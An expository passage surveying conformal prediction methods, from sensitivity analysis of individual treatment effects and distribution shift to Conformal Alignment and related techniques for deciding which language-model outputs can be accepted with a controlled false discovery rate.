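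But some of the reasons for treatment often go unrecorded. If doctors gave a drug only to patients in critical condition and didn't write this down, treated patients would tend to die sooner than untreated ones even if the drug worked. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021), Jin, Ren and Candès asked how strong such unrecorded factors would have to be to overturn a conclusion about one person. *PNAS* published the paper in 2023.

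They measured the hidden influence with a number $\Gamma$ (gamma) of at least 1. Accounting for the hidden factors as well as the recorded ones can change a person's odds of treatment by at most a factor of $\Gamma$, up or down, so the hidden factors have no influence at $\Gamma=1$. If someone's recorded characteristics imply a 50% chance of treatment, the odds are 1 to 1. At $\Gamma=2$, the hidden factors can move those odds to anywhere between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, or a chance between 33% and 67%.

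The correct weight for each calibration case is now uncertain, but it must lie between a lower limit $\ell_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. The method assumes the worst, with the lowest weights on the cases the model predicted well and the highest on those it predicted badly. With the n calibration errors in increasing order and the new case as number n + 1, the half-width of the interval is the k-th smallest error, where k is the smallest number for which

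$$\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\ell_i}{\sum_{i\le k}\ell_i+\sum_{i=k+1}^{n+1}u_i}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

With 99 calibration cases that have identical recorded characteristics and a coverage target of 90%, the half-width at $\Gamma=1$ is the 90th smallest error, as in ordinary conformal prediction. It is the 96th smallest at $\Gamma=1.5$, the 98th at $\Gamma=2$ and the largest at $\Gamma=3$. Once $\Gamma$ passes about 3.3, the interval is infinitely wide, so it gives no information about the outcome.

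The intervals only widen as $\Gamma$ grows, so Jin and colleagues define each person's $\Gamma$-value as the smallest $\Gamma$ at which the interval for that person's treatment effect includes zero. If the true hidden influence is at most 2, a person who did not benefit has at most a 10% chance of getting a $\Gamma$-value above 2. The idea goes back to a 1959 study of smoking and lung cancer, which concluded that a hidden cause would have to be implausibly closely tied to smoking to explain the link.

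Jin and colleagues tried the method on the student data that Lee and Ren later used for boosting. Assuming no hidden influence ($\Gamma=1$), 19.6% of the treated students showed evidence of a benefit. The share fell to 6.8% at $\Gamma=2$ and 3.5% at $\Gamma=3$, and about 2% of students had $\Gamma$-values above 5. Evidence of harm was rarer, at 3.6% for $\Gamma=1$ and 0.4% for $\Gamma=2$. A second procedure, whose guarantee holds with 95% probability for the particular calibration set, gave similar shares at $\Gamma=1$ but more evidence of benefit at higher values, including 9.7% of students at $\Gamma=2$.

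The 10% error limit applies to all treated students, not just the ones with evidence of a benefit, so at $\Gamma=2$ it would still hold if all of the 6.8% were mistakes. Encouragingly, in the simulations where effects varied between people, none of the people flagged as benefiting were mistakes, but the method doesn't guarantee this. The dataset is also partly artificial. Carvalho and colleagues built it in 2019 from the results of a randomised trial, to resemble a study without random assignment, so it is better evidence about the method than about teaching.

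Researchers can't determine the true $\Gamma$ from the data either, so they have to judge which values are plausible. Jin and colleagues suggested that a small experiment might help calibrate it.

### Separating two kinds of shift

In the treatment problem, the available data differ from the cases of interest in two ways. Treated and untreated people have different recorded characteristics, and the same characteristics may be associated with different outcomes in the two groups. Ai and Ren (2024) based a general method on this distinction in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*.

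When a model is used in a new setting, the inputs may shift because, for example, the new population is older. This shift can be detected from the inputs of the new cases, but a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can't be detected until new outcomes arrive. An earlier method by Cauchois and colleagues guards against the worst combination of the two shifts within a set overall distance from the original distribution. Ai and Ren instead correct for the shift in inputs and guard against the worst case only for the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

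To correct for the inputs, they train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it gives odds of 4 to 1 that an input comes from the new population, old cases with that input get four times the weight of old cases with even odds. They then raise the coverage target to allow for a hidden shift of size up to $\rho$. They mostly measure the shift by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. At $\rho=0.01$, the most harmful shift can raise the error rate from 6.3% to 10%, so to guarantee 90% coverage in the new setting, they aim for 93.7% on the reweighted data.

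One of their simulations shows the benefit of treating the hidden shift and the input shift separately. The hidden shift was 0.01 and the input shift was 0.64. Guarding against any joint shift of size 0.65 requires aiming for more than 99.99% coverage. With 1,000 calibration cases, only an infinitely wide interval can achieve that, and the joint method often produced infinite intervals. Ordinary conformal prediction and weighting alone gave short intervals that missed the 90% target. Ai and Ren's method had almost exactly 90% coverage when they set $\rho$ to the true value, and somewhat more when they set it higher.

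They found the same pattern in three applications with a target of 80%. One used the student data, with simulated outcomes and two characteristics hidden. In another, a model trained on census records from New York predicted whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000. The third predicted the answers in a replication from an earlier study of how willing people were to share COVID-19 headlines. In all three, ordinary and weighted conformal prediction fell short of the target and the joint method was too cautious. The new method came close to the target over a wide range of $\rho$ values.

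With many inputs, the classifier may estimate the weights poorly. A second version of the method also models the prediction errors, and its loss of coverage depends on the product of the estimation errors in the weights and in this model. The loss can therefore be small if either is estimated well.

Choosing $\rho$ is as hard as choosing $\Gamma$. A few labelled cases from the new setting can help estimate $\rho$. Without them, Ai and Ren suggest computing intervals for several values to show users how much wider the intervals become with more protection. For treatment effects, $\rho$ has the advantage that a few extreme cases need not make it large, because it limits only an average over the hidden factors. $\Gamma$ limits the hidden influence on every person, so there may be no useful $\Gamma$ if a hidden factor almost completely decides the treatment of a few people.

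Ai and Ren left open whether other ways of dividing up a shift would work better in some settings. One alternative is label shift, where the mix of outcomes changes but cases with a given outcome look the same as before, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. Research on such alternatives continues in *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026) and *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026), which both cite Ai and Ren's paper.

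## Deciding which AI outputs to trust

Even when old and new cases come from the same population, the cases people select can differ from the rest. *Confidence on the focal* (Jin and Ren, 2025) gives an example from drug discovery that Jin had found earlier with Candès. A conformal method with a nominal error rate of 1% ruled out every label except "active" for some compounds, but more than 30% of those compounds were inactive.

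The 1% can still be correct as an average over all compounds. If the method rules out "inactive" for 2% of compounds and is wrong about 30% of those, those errors add only 0.6 percentage points to its overall error rate. But a chemist who follows up only those compounds will waste almost a third of the work.

### Intervals for selected cases

Jin and Ren's solution is to calibrate only on cases that the same selection rule would have picked. The method swaps each calibration case in turn with the new case and reruns the rule each time. If the rule picks the calibration case in its new position, the case joins a reference set. The method then computes an ordinary conformal interval from the reference set alone.

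Suppose a chemist picks the 10 compounds with the highest predicted activity out of 1,000. The reference set is then the calibration compounds predicted to be more active than the new compound ranked eleventh. If there are 39 of them, the half-width of a 90% interval is the 36th smallest of their errors, since 0.9 × 40 = 36. If there are fewer than nine, the interval is infinitely wide, so a very strict selection rule requires a large calibration set.

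The method works for any rule that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration cases, even an optimisation program too complicated to analyse. If the rule uses their outcomes, the swap also requires the new case's outcome. That outcome is unknown, so the method has to try every possible value. Jin and Ren found shortcuts for several common rules.

They tested the method on data from 41,127 compounds in an HIV drug screen. With one way of scoring errors, ordinary conformal prediction was overconfident about the compounds with the lowest predicted activity and too cautious about those with the highest. With another way, the pattern reversed. The new method met its coverage target throughout. An older correction for selection also met it, but with much larger prediction sets.

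Earlier research had mostly aimed to limit the false coverage rate, the average share of selected cases whose intervals miss the true value. The rate counts as zero when the rule selects nothing, so if a rule selects something in only one batch out of ten, its intervals could miss every time and the rate would still be just 10%. Jin and Ren avoid this problem because their guarantee applies to the occasions when the rule selects the case.

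### Conformal Alignment

An interval is of little use when the output is a paragraph of text. In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) ask instead which outputs of a foundation model people can use without checking each one. They call an output aligned if it has the property desired in that context. For a computer-written X-ray report, this might be agreement with a radiologist's report. The paper opens with the need for AI outputs to match human values, but they use "alignment" to describe a single output, not a model's goals. Ren does not state personal views on AI safety or policy in this paper or its 2025 follow-up.

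The method needs a set of reference prompts with expert answers. It runs the model on each prompt and scores the output against the expert's answer. An output counts as good if it scores above a cutoff c, and bad otherwise. Part of the reference set is used to train a predictor that estimates the score without the expert's answer. One useful input to the predictor is how much the model's answers agree when it answers the same question 20 times. The rest of the reference set is the calibration set.

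For each new output, the method tests the hypothesis that the output is bad. The test comes from conformal selection, which Jin and Candès introduced in 2023 for problems such as shortlisting drug candidates. Write $A$ for an output's true score, $\hat A$ for its predicted score and n for the number of calibration outputs. The p-value of new output j is

$$p_j=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ A_i\le c,\ \hat A_i\ge \hat A_j\}}{n+1},$$

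where i runs over the calibration set. It is small when few bad calibration outputs looked as good as the new one.

This works by the same ranking argument as conformal intervals. The list of all n + 1 outputs starts with the bad ones, from the highest predicted score to the lowest, followed by the good ones. If the new output is bad, its p-value is its position in the list divided by n + 1, so the chance that it is bad and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t.

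BH then decides which outputs to accept, and people review the others. Suppose there are 99 calibration outputs and five new ones, with p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.41. The third output's p-value of 0.04 means that three bad calibration outputs had predicted scores at least as high as its own. At a target FDR of 0.10, the BH thresholds are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third p-value is below its threshold and the last two are above theirs, so BH accepts the first three outputs.

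If one of these three is bad, the share of errors is 33%, but the 10% is an average over repetitions of the procedure. If each repetition accepted three outputs, for example, three repetitions in ten could include one error. As with the false coverage rate, if the method rarely accepts anything, the share of errors may be well above 10% when it does.

Earlier conformal methods for language models offered other guarantees. One generates answers until the set probably contains a good one, but the user still has to find it. When Gui, Jin and Ren tried this on trivia questions, more than 40% of the sets had at least four different answers. Another deletes doubtful claims until the remaining text is probably correct, but this can leave the text vague.

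### Trivia questions and chest X-rays

The experiments date from 2024 and used models that were small even then. In the main experiment, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat answered questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The results are averages over 500 runs of 500 test questions each. An answer counted as good if it shared enough words, in the same order, with the reference answer.

The FDR stayed within the target for both models, but the power differed greatly. At a target of 0.05, the method accepted almost none of OPT-13B's good answers and up to half of LLaMA's. About half of OPT-13B's answers were wrong, compared with at most a quarter of LLaMA's. A method that has to keep errors to 5% can accept more answers when the model is usually right.

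Gui, Jin and Ren also asked each model for the probability that its answer was correct. For a target error rate of 10%, for example, they accepted answers with a stated probability of at least 90%. The models were overconfident, so the error rate exceeded the target. This method also found fewer of the good answers than Conformal Alignment did. Simple measures of word overlap among the 20 answers predicted correctness much better than the models' stated probabilities.

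A few hundred reference questions were enough for fairly high power. With 500, the method used 100 to tune the measures of agreement, 250 to train the predictor and 150 for calibration. Increasing the total to 2,000 raised power only slightly, mainly at strict targets, but made the results more stable.

The other application was chest X-ray reports. A program called CheXbert converted each report into 14 yes-or-no labels for medical findings, and a computer-written report counted as good if at least 12 labels matched those of the radiologist's report. The FDR again stayed within the target, but power was lower than for the trivia questions. In one example, the model wrongly described an enlarged heart. The report's predicted score was 0.194, below that run's threshold of 0.592, so the method left it for a person to check.

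### What counts as an error

The FDR guarantee covers only errors as defined by the chosen score. For example, one TriviaQA question asks for the name of the club in the film *Cabaret*. LLaMA answered "Kit Kat Klub", but the automatic score marked this wrong because the reference answer was "KitKat". The method accepted the answer, so it counted as a false discovery in the experiment, though most people would call it correct.

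Wrong outputs can also pass, which is more worrying. Because the score rewards shared words, "King George V" would pass when the correct answer is "King George VI". An X-ray report can have two wrong labels and still count as good, however serious those two findings are. A target of 5% guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of accepted reports differ from the radiologist's on three or more labels. Gui, Jin and Ren acknowledge that CheXbert's labels can also differ from those of human readers. They suggest using human evaluations instead, and regard the choice of score as an open problem.

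The other main condition is exchangeability. A hospital that buys a new scanner, starts treating different patients or updates its language model can't assume that its old reference cases still apply. If only the mix of inputs has changed, Jin and Candès's weighted version of conformal selection can correct for it, much as weights correct for differences in follow-up between patients, but the method can't correct for a model that has started to make different mistakes.

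### Changing the ranking along the way

Conformal Alignment trains its predictor once and can't improve it after looking at the calibration labels. Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, removed this restriction. Their method, adaptive conformal selection, mixes the calibration outputs with the new ones and removes them one at a time, starting with the least promising. At each step, it estimates the share of errors among the new outputs that remain as

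$$\frac{m}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1+\text{bad calibration outputs left}}{\text{new outputs left}},$$

where m is the original number of new outputs. It stops when the estimate reaches the target and accepts the new outputs that are left.

If the ranking never changes, this method gives the same answer as BH. In the example with five new outputs, $m/(n+1)$ is 0.05. While four new outputs remain, at least ten bad calibration outputs also remain, so the estimate is at least 0.05 × 11/4, or about 0.14. The fourth new output is then removed, leaving three. When only five bad calibration outputs are left, the estimate falls to 0.05 × 6/3 = 0.10, and the method accepts the same three outputs as before.

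The advantage is that the analyst can reorder the remaining outputs at every step, for instance by retraining the predictor on the calibration outputs already removed. The analyst can see the features of all the remaining outputs, but not which are new and which are bad calibration outputs. If the next output removed is bad, it is therefore equally likely to be any of the remaining bad ones, whether new or from the calibration set. Ren and Candès's adaptive knockoff filter similarly hides the signs of the remaining scores.

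Experts already review the new outputs that the method removes, and their verdicts can also serve as extra training data during the process, to help rank the remaining outputs.

Gui and colleagues tested ACS on LLaMA-2-13B-chat's answers to 1,000 reading-comprehension questions, with a target FDR of 0.10. ACS had higher power than ordinary conformal selection, and expert verdicts raised its power further. The gains were largest when only 100 labelled answers were available at the start. Results for the X-ray reports were similar. However, the researchers assumed that the verdict on each removed output would be available in time for the next update, which came every 20 steps. In a hospital, the program would have to wait whenever radiologists fell behind.

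The analyst can also adjust the ranking for goals other than accuracy. In a drug discovery test, Gui and colleagues favoured compounds unlike the other remaining candidates and got a more varied shortlist than ordinary conformal selection produced.

ACS needs all the new outputs at the start, so it doesn't suit a chatbot that has to decide about each answer as it comes. Conformal Alignment has a related drawback, because whether an output passes depends on the rest of its batch. The output with a p-value of 0.04 passes in the example, but it would fail if the other four had p-values near 1, because its threshold would then be 0.02.

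### Criticism and alternatives

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) say in *COIN* that Conformal Alignment is slow, because it compares every new output with the whole calibration set, and that BH rejects many correct answers. The point about speed seems weak, because a computer can compare 1,000 new outputs with 1,000 calibration outputs in a fraction of a second. That takes only a million comparisons of two numbers. Generating 20 answers to every question takes far longer.

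The point about rejected answers is more serious. In their question-answering experiments, COIN kept more correct answers than Conformal Alignment while meeting the error target. But the two methods also rank answers differently, so BH may not explain the whole gap.

COIN accepts every answer whose uncertainty score is below a fixed threshold, so each answer can be accepted or rejected on its own. To choose the threshold, it counts the errors among the calibration answers that each candidate threshold would accept, then computes an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. It uses the highest threshold that keeps this limit within the target. For example, with 95% confidence and a target of 10%, a threshold must accept at least 29 calibration answers if none are wrong, and at least 46 if one is wrong.

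COIN's guarantee holds with 95% confidence for the calibration set the user actually has, while Conformal Alignment's is an average over possible calibration sets. But COIN needs independent draws from one population, and Conformal Alignment needs only exchangeability. *A Linear Expectation Constraint for Selective Prediction and Routing with False-Discovery Control* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with COIN, instead limits the expected number of accepted errors to a set fraction of the expected number of accepted answers.

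Other researchers have applied the approach to medical decisions. *Act or Defer*, a 2026 paper on foundation models for health records, presents a method that first picks patients for immediate action while controlling the FDR. The method then gives doctors a prediction set for each remaining patient.

### Graded risks and flexible targets

All these methods treat an output as either good or bad, but some errors are worse than others. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, let the risk L of using an output take any value from 0 to 1. It could be the money wasted on an inactive compound, or the squared error in a predicted hospital stay. They compute a kind of e-value for each output, a non-negative number $e$ for which the average of $L\,e$ is at most 1. If the user accepts an output only when $e\ge 1/\alpha$, then

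$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\,\mathbf 1\{e\ge 1/\alpha\}\big]\ \le\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[L\,e]\ \le\ \alpha .$$

This limits the total risk but not the risk of each accepted output. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and 100 new outputs, the expected total is at most 10. If the method accepts only 20 of them, their average risk could be as high as 0.5. Bai and Jin therefore offer a second procedure that limits the average risk per accepted output. When every risk is either 0 or 1, this second procedure reduces to conformal selection.

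Users of Conformal Alignment also have to choose the target FDR in advance. Someone who tries 5%, finds that BH accepts nothing and switches to 20% can't rely on the guarantee any more. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) presents a method that allows such changes, based on e-values and e-BH. E-values help because the e-BH bound on the false share of the list holds for every q at once. So if the user looks at the data and settles on a level $\hat q$,

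$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{false share of the list}}{\hat q}\right]\ \le\ 1 .$$

The e-values must not depend on the target level. According to *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, this rules out directly using the e-values that Lee and Ren designed for grouped data, which depend on a cutoff computed from the data.
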